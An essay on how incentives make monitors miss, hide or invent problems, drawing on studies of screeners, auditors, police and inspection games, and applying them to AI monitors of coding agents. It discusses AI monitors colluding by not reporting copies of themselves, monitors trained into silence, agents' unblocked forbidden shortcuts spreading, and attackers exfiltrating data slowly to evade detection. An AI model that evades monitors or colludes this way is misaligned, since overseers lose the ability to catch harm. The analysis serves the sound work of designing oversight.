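Rewarding people for each problem they find can lead them to cause problems. The training organisation SANS gives the hypothetical example of a company that offers a free lunch to any employee who finds an infected computer. SANS suggests that within two weeks, staff would be browsing dubious websites and downloading free screensavers in the hope of an infection. The infections they reported would be real, but the company would be less safe than before the offer.

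False catches are easier to produce when nobody checks them. Adamson and Rentschler (2025), in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, analyse a police officer who earns a bonus *B* for every crime that ends in a punishment, whether or not the right person is punished. A reviewer examines a share *θ* of the cases, and the officer pays a penalty *P* if the person was innocent. A false punishment is therefore worth

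*B* − *θP*

to the officer. With a bonus of $100, a penalty of $500 and reviews of one case in ten, the officer gains $50 on average from punishing an innocent person. The penalty would have to exceed $1,000, or the reviews would have to cover more than one case in five, before false punishments stopped paying.

The officer in the model must divide limited resources between patrolling, which interrupts more thefts, and investigating, which makes it more likely that the thief is the one punished. A large bonus encourages the officer to patrol and to investigate carelessly. A severe penalty for mistakes has the opposite effect, and could let crime rise because the officer patrols less. In Adamson and Rentschler's earlier, purely theoretical version, crime is lowest when the two incentives are balanced, but at that point a larger bonus would increase the number of innocent people punished.

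Adamson and Rentschler then ran an experiment that varied the severity of the reprimand officers received for punishing an innocent person. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments and raised civilians' incomes without changing the amount of crime. However, the experiment was a simplified game, and real officers have other motives and could respond to a severe penalty by avoiding difficult cases.

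The experiment also showed that a count of catches can be misleading. Police forces often report a clearance rate, the share of crimes for which they have charged or punished someone. Adamson and Rentschler found that this rate could suggest better policing when the results were unambiguously worse. If the police punish 30 thieves and 10 innocent people for 100 thefts, the clearance rate is 40 per cent. Punishing 20 more innocent people and no more thieves would raise it to 60 per cent.

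According to the *Miami Herald*, an officer told an internal inquiry in 2014 that colleagues had been instructed to arrest any black person with a criminal record whom they saw walking through the area, and to pin unsolved burglaries on them. The officer said the aim was a clearance rate of 100 per cent.

Money can similarly influence whole departments. The Institute for Justice's *Bad Apples or Bad Laws?* (2015) describes American civil forfeiture laws, which let the government take property it suspects was involved in a crime without convicting or even charging the owner. In most states and under federal law, the police could keep some or all of the proceeds. Critics argue that this leads the police to seize property instead of fighting other crimes. Defenders reply that abuses come from a few bad officers and that the money pays for more policing. Either way, the department gains as much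 from a mistaken seizure as from a justified one, unless the owner gets the property back.

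## What makes monitors miss threats or stay silent?

A monitor may fail to notice a real threat, or may notice it and choose not to report it. The log looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A bonus for honesty won't help a baggage screener who didn't see the knife, nor will more training stop an inspector from taking bribes.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, *sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell targets from harmless items, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer wants before calling something a target. Let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, and let *z* convert a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. Then

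sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive criterion means that the observer leans towards answering "nothing there".

| Observer | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Equally able, higher criterion | 70% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Less able, same criterion | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

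The last two observers both miss 30 per cent of targets. One can tell targets from non-targets well and only needs to speak up more often, while the other needs better training or equipment.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In laboratory experiments, the miss rate can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent when the only change is that targets become rarer. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of trials contained a target with one in which 40 to 60 per cent did.

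Searchers seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets (their sensitivity). When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.37). The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller among professional screeners and radiologists than among novices.

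Some of this shift is sensible, because a moderately suspicious item is less likely to be a target when targets are rare. If *p* is the base rate, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*/*M* ] / *d*′

Suppose 2 per cent of bags contain a target and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The best criterion for the original observer in the table is then about 1.5, and the observer misses 59 per cent of targets. A searcher who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss many rare targets. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is zero. A searcher who treats the two mistakes as equally bad will flag too few bags for an airport, where misses matter far more.

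### Does feedback help?

Caruso and colleagues found that telling searchers after each trial whether they were right made the shift larger, by 0.97 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 1.86) compared with no feedback. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication.

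When people classify items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they often start to put milder cases into it. In several recent search experiments, withholding feedback removed the usual tendency to miss more targets as they become rare, but did not reverse it.

Working monitors seldom get feedback on every case, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the effect in the field. But an analyst soon learns that an alarm was false and may never hear about a miss, which probably leads analysts to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

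The average of 1.80 may also be too high because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Missing studies are unlikely to reverse the finding. However, the shift could be larger in cancer screening and airport checks, which involve rates well below 1 per cent. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2 to 5 per cent, and the shift grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

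### Giving up too soon

A searcher can also miss a target by stopping before looking at it. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to find a T among 24 similar shapes. They scored each student by subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate. The average score was 56 points when half the displays contained a T and 40 points when a tenth did. When targets were rare, students who searched longer before deciding there was no T tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.79).

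Making people search better has proved hard. Peltier and Becker describe seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection increased only when people had short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, but false alarms increased too. The planted attacks that some employers use are a related idea. However, a later experiment by Kunar and others with simulated mammograms found fewer misses when two people read each image.

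Employers could instead select people who are good at the task. In an earlier study of 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Visual memory, vigilance, control of attention, introversion and performance on common targets together explained more than half of the variation among Peltier and Becker's students. Performance on common targets was the best single predictor, and testing it takes only a few minutes. The study was exploratory, and its subjects were students rather than professional searchers.

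### Paying more for rare targets

Paying more for rare finds helps somewhat. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three household objects in displays of eight. Half of the displays contained one of the three, which was the common target in 70 per cent of cases, the middle one in 20 per cent and the rare one in 10 per cent. A correct answer within a second earned points, which served as tickets in a lottery for £25 prizes.

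One group of 36 people received one point for finding the common target, two for the middle one and seven for the rare one. A second group of 36 received two points for finding any target. The odds of missing the rare target were about 3.8 times the odds of missing the common one in the first group, and about 7.4 times in the second.

So the extra pay roughly halved the gap. Finding the rare target paid seven times as much, but it appeared a seventh as often, so the two targets were worth the same overall. People still missed the rare one more often. The comparison between the groups was exploratory. Half of all displays contained some target, so the experiment shows how people divide their attention among targets, but it gives little information about how to keep a guard alert when nearly every case is harmless.

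### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers do a very similar job when they approve or refuse Claude Code's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares their decisions with those of the classifier that can decide in their place. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

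The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. This puts *θ*, from the earlier discussion of two monitors, at about 3, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 7. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, which could be measured because every command was known to be dangerous.

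Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have learned from dozens of harmless requests to expect another. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether testers had become less able to recognise danger or just more willing to approve.

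There are other reasons for caution. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage their own code, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them read more carefully. Anthropic also makes the classifier, and it published the results while announcing that the classifier would become the default.

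Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these limits to explain easily. Users accept 97 per cent of requests to run a command or make a change, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

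### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who had an obvious reason to report good news. A typical audit cost about $480, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

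- Researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received about $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

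The old system had produced largely false information. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the ordinary factories were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Auditors put 73 per cent of these readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

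The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the reformed group. This is unusually good evidence that poor incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused the false reports.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories account for some of this, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from factories far above the limit, the ones the regulator punished most severely.

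Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, and they argue that each depends on the others. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the work. If the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements, an independent auditor may still invent them. Without checks, an auditor who earns a higher fee can still take bribes. They have some evidence about the effect of the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began, but other things could have changed at the same time.

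The bonus rewarded auditors for being right, whether or not they found a violation, so it didn't tempt them to invent violations, as paying for each catch does.

### Bonuses for incident-free periods

Many employers reward workers for going a certain time without an accident. In 2010, 22 per cent of American manufacturers had a scheme that rewarded low rates of reported injuries, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). A typical scheme might pay each worker $100 for a year with no reported injury.

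A worker can earn the bonus by avoiding injuries or by hiding them. Suppose that the pain and risk of discipline from hiding an injury are as bad for a worker as losing $300, and that taking care reduces the chance of an injury by 10 percentage points.

| Bonus | What the worker does after an injury | Cost of the injury to the worker | Value of taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Reports it and loses the bonus | $200 | $20 |
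| $1,000 | Hides it and keeps the bonus | $300 | $30 |

(The table leaves out the pain the worker suffers either way.) A bonus five times as large increases the reward for care by only half, and the employer stops hearing about injuries. Once the bonus exceeds the cost of hiding an injury, increasing it further gives the worker no more reason to be careful.

The temptation not to report an injury is strongest near the end of the bonus period. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Do You Need a Safety Incentive Program?* (2024) asks who would want to report an injury a few days before an award for an injury-free month. Once someone reports one, the bonus is lost and no longer encourages people to take care. Group bonuses can make matters worse because colleagues may pressure the injured person to stay silent. If 20 people each stand to lose $100, a single report costs the group $2,000.

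BP tied bonuses at its Texas City refinery to low injury rates. An explosion there in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This doesn't show that the bonuses caused the silence, let alone the explosion.

Little general evidence supports this argument. GAO found only two studies that tested whether such schemes affect injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. The experts and industry officials it interviewed still thought the schemes might discourage reports. By 2018, the American workplace-safety regulator allowed the schemes only if employers took adequate steps to make workers feel free to report. Employers could instead reward people for pointing out hazards, although ASSP warns that this can produce many observations of little value.

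A bonus for incident-free periods is probably riskier for security teams than for factory workers. A broken arm is hard to hide, but the security team may be the only people who could discover a breach. They can protect their bonus by not looking very hard, or by recording a breach as a minor fault.

### Threats against people who report

Someone who notices wrongdoing may also keep quiet out of fear. In *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) analyse a case in which a manager relies on an employee to report a corrupt official. The official cannot see the employee's reports but can see whether an investigation follows, and threatens to retaliate if one does.

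If the manager investigates only after a complaint, any investigation proves that the employee complained. An official who threatens to punish the employee for complaining never has to carry out the threat if the employee is frightened into silence. The manager then receives no complaints and cannot tell whether the official is honest or the employee is afraid.

The remedy is to investigate sometimes when nobody has complained. Suppose the manager investigates 60 per cent of the time after a complaint and 20 per cent of the time without one. An employee who complains can then plausibly deny it. Even if the employee stayed silent, the official would have to carry out the threat one time in five, which makes intimidation less attractive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest finding a ratio of the two rates that makes people willing to complain, then raising both rates in proportion. A manager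 could begin with 15 and 5 per cent, for example, and move up to 60 and 20.

A change at the British panel that reviews company accounts fits this explanation. Until 2004, the panel investigated only after complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began examining some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only suggestive, because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

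### Fewer reports, more crime

Bribes can silence a monitor as well as threats. In Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, a criminal can pay the monitor to destroy the evidence. The number of reports then depends on two things:

reports = crimes × share of monitors who refuse the bribe

| | Crimes | Share of monitors who refuse | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 50% | 20 |
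| Monitors become easier to bribe | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Monitors become harder to bribe | 25 | 90% | 23 |

In the second row, reports fall by 40 per cent while crime rises by half, because criminals have found that they can bribe monitors to stay silent. In the third row, reports rise although crime falls. Ortner and Chassang prove that a change in the monitors' pay can make reports and crime each rise or fall, in any combination. They cite a study from India in which having more women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women but fewer actual crimes.

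Comparing reports from differently paid monitors at the same time is more informative than comparing reports before and after a change in pay. If the monitors face the same criminals and one group reports more, that group is refusing more bribes. Ortner and Chassang show that moving pay slightly towards the scheme that produces more reports will then reduce crime, provided nothing else about the monitors' behaviour changes.

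They also show that an employer can make bribery more expensive by paying monitors more. Suppose a crime is worth $10,000 to the criminal, prosecution would cost the criminal $20,000, and the employer has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a false report and dismissing the monitor. A monitor who earns *w* would lose 0.2*w* on average by filing a false report, and will accept any bribe larger than that. To make the necessary bribe as large as the gain from the crime, the employer must pay every monitor $50,000.

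The employer could instead pay half of the monitors $50,000 and the others nothing extra, without revealing which are which. A criminal who offers every monitor $10,000 gives up the whole gain. One who offers a token bribe has a 50 per cent chance of being refused, which makes the expected loss from prosecution $10,000. Neither bribe leaves the criminal an expected profit, and the average wage bill is halved. In a New York operation, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, which similarly left other contractors unsure which inspectors they could safely bribe.

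Paying monitors random amounts does not always make them more expensive to bribe. Monitors already differ in how much they dislike lying, and criminals cannot see this. Depending on how those differences are distributed, random pay can make bribery cheaper, and equal pay is then better.

### Which of these causes affect AI monitors?

AI monitors do not get tired. Anthropic's classifier had a flat detection rate over long sessions, which is direct evidence of this for one system. But AI monitors can still stop searching too soon. The AI analysts that took an empty search result as a sign that there had been no attack made much the same mistake as a student who gives up before reaching the T.

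An AI monitor can also learn from its training data that attacks are rare. Training on labelled examples resembles getting feedback after every trial, the condition in which people's criterion rises most. However, Caruso and colleagues studied only people.

What the monitor learned may then be wrong for the place where it works. Let *p*₀ be the base rate in training and *p* the base rate in use. If attacks and harmless actions each look the same as before, the correct odds that an action is an attack are

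correct odds = monitor's odds × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

Suppose one action in 1,000 was an attack during training, and the monitor gives a new action a 1 per cent chance of being an attack. If an attacker's campaign has since raised the rate to one in ten, the correct probability for that action is about 53 per cent. A monitor that flags only actions it scores above 5 per cent would miss it.

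This is easier to correct in software than in a person. An operator who knows both base rates can quickly adjust the scores or the threshold, and the setting will not drift during a shift. Correction is harder with a language model that only answers "block" or "allow", because the operator cannot see the base rate implicit in its answers and would have to estimate the model's criterion from tests.

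Money and threats do not affect an AI monitor as they affect an inspector, but training can create a similar problem. Rewarding a monitor for every session without a recorded incident would work like a bonus for incident-free periods. If incidents were recorded because the monitor raised alarms, training would teach it to stay silent. A monitor could also collude without a bribe by declining to report copies of itself, as OpenAI's critic feared.

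If the team that runs a company's AI agents also chooses the monitor and sets its threshold, it may prefer one that rarely interrupts, much as Gujarat's factories preferred lenient auditors. Borrowing from the Gujarat reforms, the company could give those decisions to someone else and recheck a random sample of the monitor's verdicts. Users can also turn the checks off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

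## What happens when attackers respond to the defender's incentives?

An employer who changes a monitor's pay or the penalty for attackers, and assumes that the base rate of attacks will stay the same, commits the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Tsebelis (1989) uses this term in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. People deciding whether to go out without an umbrella need to know only the chance of rain, but drivers deciding whether to speed must also consider that the police choose where to patrol partly according to how many drivers speed.

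### The inspection game

The standard model of this problem is the *inspection game*. An inspector decides whether to check a case, a potential violator decides whether to break the rules, and neither sees the other's choice. Checking costs the inspector *c*, and a catch earns *b*, which is larger than *c*. A violator gains *g* if the inspector does not check and loses *p* if the inspector does. (Here *p* is the penalty, no longer the base rate.)

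| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | Violator −*p*, inspector *b* − *c* | Violator *g*, inspector 0 |
| Comply | Violator 0, inspector −*c* | Violator 0, inspector 0 |

If the inspector always checked, nobody would violate the rules and the checks would waste money. But if the inspector then stopped checking, the inspected party would have reason to violate them again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, the inspector checks at random and the inspected party violates at random, and neither can gain by changing only its own rate.

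Let *v* be the share of cases in which someone violates and *i* the share that the inspector checks. A check earns *vb* − *c* on average, and not checking earns nothing. The inspector is therefore indifferent when

*v* = *c*/*b*

A violation earns (1 − *i*)*g* − *ip* on average, and complying earns nothing. The violator is therefore indifferent when

*i* = *g*/(*g* + *p*)

If *c* is 1, *b* is 20, *g* is 1 and *p* is 9, violations occur in 5 per cent of cases and the inspector checks 10 per cent.

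The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and the inspection rate depends only on the violator's. Tsebelis concludes that a harsher penalty reduces enforcement without changing the amount of crime. The table shows this for 10,000 cases, along with the effect of a larger reward for the inspector.

| | Violations | Checks | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 450 |
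| Penalty raised from 9 to 19 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Reward raised from 20 to 40 | 250 | 1,000 | 25 | 225 |

A harsher penalty may well deter people at first. But inspectors then find too little to justify the cost of checking, so they check less until violations return to 5 per cent. Doubling the reward for a catch from 20 to 40 makes checking worthwhile even when violations are rarer, so violations fall to 2.5 per cent. The employer pays nothing extra, because 25 catches at 40 each cost as much as 50 at 20. Cheaper checks also reduce violations, which is one advantage of AI monitors. With the reward at 20, cutting the cost of a check from 1 to 0.1 would lower the violation rate to 0.5 per cent.

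Catches fall by half in both altered examples, although one has twice as many violations as the other. An employer who saw only the number of catches could not tell the two examples apart.

Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether such a simple model could support these conclusions. Bianco thought the model should let the two sides meet repeatedly. Ordeshook thought two players were too few, and accused Tsebelis of some technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis.

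### Fines for the inspector and imperfect checks

The claim that penalties do not affect crime also assumes that the inspector doesn't receive the fine. In a version described by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, the inspector keeps the fine *f* and suffers a loss equal to the violator's gain *g* whenever a violation escapes. Each check catches a violator with probability *d*. The equilibrium is

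*v* = *c*/[*d*(*g* + *f*)] and *i* = *g*/[*d*(*g* + *f*)]

A higher fine now reduces violations because it also increases the inspector's reward. If a check costs 0.5 and never misses, a violator gains 1 and the fine is 9, the violation rate is again 5 per cent and the inspection rate 10 per cent. Raising the fine to 19 halves both rates.

An inspector whose checks are less accurate can end up catching more violators. If each check has a 50% chance of missing a violation, the violation rate and the check rate both double. Out of 10,000 cases, there are then 1,000 violations and 2,000 checks, and the inspector catches 100 violators instead of 50. If the checks caught fewer than one violator in ten, even checking every case would not deter anyone.

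Kolokoltsov and colleagues also describe models in which the violator breaks the rules in whichever way the inspector is most likely to miss. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of thefts that copy a whole database at once, but only 20 per cent of those that copy it slowly. Attackers who learn this will copy slowly if they have time, and in use the monitor will catch close to 20 per cent of thefts, whatever its average in tests.

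### When attackers can see the inspection rate

A tax office may publish the share of returns it audits, and hackers can probe a software filter until they know roughly what it blocks. In such cases the inspector in effect moves first, and violators respond to what they see. In the original example, if the share of cases inspected falls from just above 10 per cent to just below it, everyone switches from complying to violating.

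A larger reward for catches can increase violations. Suppose the inspector also receives blame worth 3 for every uncaught violation. Checking slightly more than 10 per cent of cases deters everyone, so the inspector receives no blame and no rewards. If the inspector checks slightly fewer, everyone violates and about a tenth are caught. With a reward of 20 per catch, the inspector then gains about 2 per case from catches but loses about 2.7 from blame, and so prefers to deter violations. With a reward of 40, the gain rises to about 4, and the inspector prefers to let everyone violate.

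| Reward for a catch | Violations if the inspection rate is hidden | Violations if the inspector sets a visible rate first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3% | 0% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ only in whether violators know the inspection rate before they act. If they don't, checking less cannot attract more of them, so the inspector has no reason to check less. If they do, an inspector with a large enough reward benefits from a steady supply of violators.

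The employer could avoid this by fixing the rate at 11 per cent and paying for checks instead of catches. In the model, this would deter everyone at a cost of 0.11 per case. The employer would still need a way, such as planting attacks, to confirm that the inspector was really looking.

### Paying for catches when deterrence works

The jump from no violations to 100 per cent occurs because all the violators in the example are alike. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, analyse a more gradual version in which some people gain more from an offence than others. Potential offenders know the detection rate, but the inspector's employer sees only the number of catches. In their simplest example, the share of people who offend is 100 per cent minus the detection rate:

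| Detection rate | Offenders among 100 people | Catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

Detection rates of 30 and 70 per cent both produce 21 catches, although the lower rate leaves more than twice as many offenders. An inspector paid by catches earns the same at either rate and will choose the lower one because it takes less work. No payment based on catches, however generous, can therefore motivate an inspector to achieve a detection rate above 50 per cent, and an inspector who deterred everyone would earn nothing because there would be nobody to catch.

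Doubling the fine in this example does not help, because catches then peak at a detection rate of 25 per cent and half of the people still offend. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that in other cases a harsher fine can even increase offending, because it lowers the highest detection rate that pay can induce.

Inspectors who care strongly about preventing crime choose a stricter detection rate, and a bonus for catches then encourages them to relax it. Suppose that monitoring takes no effort and that each offence bothers the inspector as much as losing $8. With a bonus of $10 a catch, the inspector's best detection rate is 90 per cent. Raising the bonus to $20 lowers the best rate to 70 per cent, and offences triple. All the catches are genuine, so checking only for manufactured catches would not reveal the problem.

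An AI monitor could learn to be lax in the same way if it were rewarded for catching attacks and trained long enough for attackers to adapt to it. This should not happen if training scores each case separately, because letting one attack pass then never gives the monitor more attacks to catch.

### Laboratory tests

Real people may not calculate as carefully as the players in these models. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) describe an experiment at the University of Leipzig that tested whether harsher penalties deter theft. They divided 196 people into potential thieves and inspectors, who played 30 rounds with changing partners. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one potential thief and earned 10 for catching a thief. The penalty was 6 points in half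 the rounds and 25 in the other half.

Thieves kept what they had stolen even if an inspector caught them, so the predicted inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the penalty. Thefts and inspections both fell when the penalty rose, although the prediction was that inspections would fall from 83 to 20 per cent and thefts would stay at 50 per cent. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), an earlier presentation of the experiment, estimates that the harsher penalty reduced thefts by 21 percentage points and inspections by only 15.

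The inspectors responded in the direction the theory predicts, but much too weakly. They checked too often when the penalty was high, which made theft unprofitable on average, and the thieves stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter crime because people are not fully rational. Inspectors with years of experience might come closer to the theory than students with 30 rounds of practice, but the students learned after every round whether a theft had occurred, and few real inspectors get such good feedback. Studies of real crime disagree on whether harsher punishment has any effect.

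The prediction about rewards held up better. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran a similar experiment with 200 people and varied the inspectors' reward instead of the penalty. A larger reward reduced theft, as predicted, but also led to more inspections, which the theory had not predicted. People seem to respond to their opponents' incentives and also, more than the theory predicts, to their own.

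Repeating the game also matters, as Bianco had argued. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which an employee chose whether to work or shirk, and an employer could pay 15 points to inspect. An employee caught shirking lost a wage of 20 points. In a single round, the equilibrium is for employees to shirk 75 per cent of the time and employers to inspect 75 per cent of the time. Over repeated rounds, employers inspected 70 per cent of the time, but employees shirked only 46 per cent.

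In other versions, the employer could spend up to 5 points after each round to raise or lower the employee's points by three times the amount spent. A selfish player in a single round would never do this.

| What the employer could do | Shirking |
|---|---|
| Only inspect | 46% |
| Punish, but only after inspecting | 29% |
| Reward, but only after inspecting | 29% |
| Reward with or without inspecting | 15% |

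Punishment was no more effective when employers could punish without inspecting. Rewards suit a lasting relationship between an employer and an employee, and it is hard to see how a company could use them on anonymous hackers.

Rewards for good behaviour may also backfire if the inspector has to pay them. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) tested bonuses for people who comply, which in standard theory encourage violations. If the inspector in the original example had to pay 1 to each person found complying, checks would cost more on average, and the violation rate would rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent before they were worthwhile again. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, as theory predicts for that version of the game.

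In *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022) let enforcers pay 50 points for a 50 per cent chance of catching a thief. The potential thief saw whether the enforcer had paid before deciding how much to steal. More enforcers paid when they would receive the 250-point fine than when it went to charity. Given the same chance of detection, the threat of a fine also deterred theft somewhat more when the enforcer would receive it.

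The experiment could not have shown that rewards can increase violations when inspectors move first, so this result is not evidence against that idea. Even when the enforcer was watching, a thief who took everything gained 250 points and lost an average of 125 in fines, for an average net gain of 125. Enforcers therefore had little reason to fear that watching would leave them without thieves to fine. They also had only one level of enforcement available, so they could not make it slightly too weak to deter theft.

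Deterrence also requires attackers to know, or at least guess, how closely someone is watching. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Before deciding, that member knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which an enforcer had set between 25 and 85 per cent.

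When someone had deliberately chosen the penalty, enforcers set higher detection rates for higher penalties, the opposite of Tsebelis's prediction. However, the enforcers had to pay for monitoring to protect a donation, rather than earning a reward per catch. Potential thieves guessed about the same detection rate whatever the penalty, so the additional monitoring could catch more of them but could hardly deter them.

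### Attacks that do not respond to incentives

Accidents, such as a disk failing or an AI agent misreading an instruction, happen just as often whether or not anyone is likely to check for them. An employer can therefore treat their base rate as a given.

Paying for catches makes more sense here. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its tasks and a check costs 1. An inspector who earns 20 for each catch would earn an average of only 0.4 per check, less than the check costs, and so would not check. A reward above 50 makes it worthwhile to check every task, so the inspector finds the mistakes, though the agent still makes just as many.

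The overeager agents that Claude Code's classifier stops are mostly trying to finish a task, so their behaviour seems closer to an accident than to a calculated attack. But behaviour can adapt to inspection without calculation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse a population whose members copy whichever behaviour seems to be working for others, and violations spread when violators do better than those who comply. Training that rewards finished tasks could have a similar effect on an AI agent. If a monitor blocks only some forbidden shortcuts, the ones it misses will tend to become more common, even if the agent never considers the monitor.

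Deterrence also requires a penalty, and many AI monitors only block the action. When an attacker loses nothing by failing, *p* is zero, and the formula *g*/(*g* + *p*) gives an inspection rate of 100 per cent. If even one attempt in a hundred goes unchecked, the attacker gains by continuing to try. A filter that suspends the accounts of repeat offenders imposes only a small penalty if a new account is free.

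## Can planted attacks give a monitor a reason to look?

An employer who pays a monitor for checking cases rather than catching attacks needs to know whether the monitor checked them. Planting attacks is one way to find out, because the employer already knows the right answer in those cases. If the monitor's pay depends on getting those cases right, planted attacks can also make it worthwhile to examine every case, including the many without a planted attack.

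### The restaurant till

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that works this way. Rahman's 2010 draft explains it with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report whether the money matches the bills. She is too busy to count it herself, so she cannot tell whether Bob did.

A flat wage gives Bob no reason to count, since he earns the same if he goes home early. If Ann pays a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he can report one every night without opening the till, and he can do the same with an all-clear if she pays for that instead.

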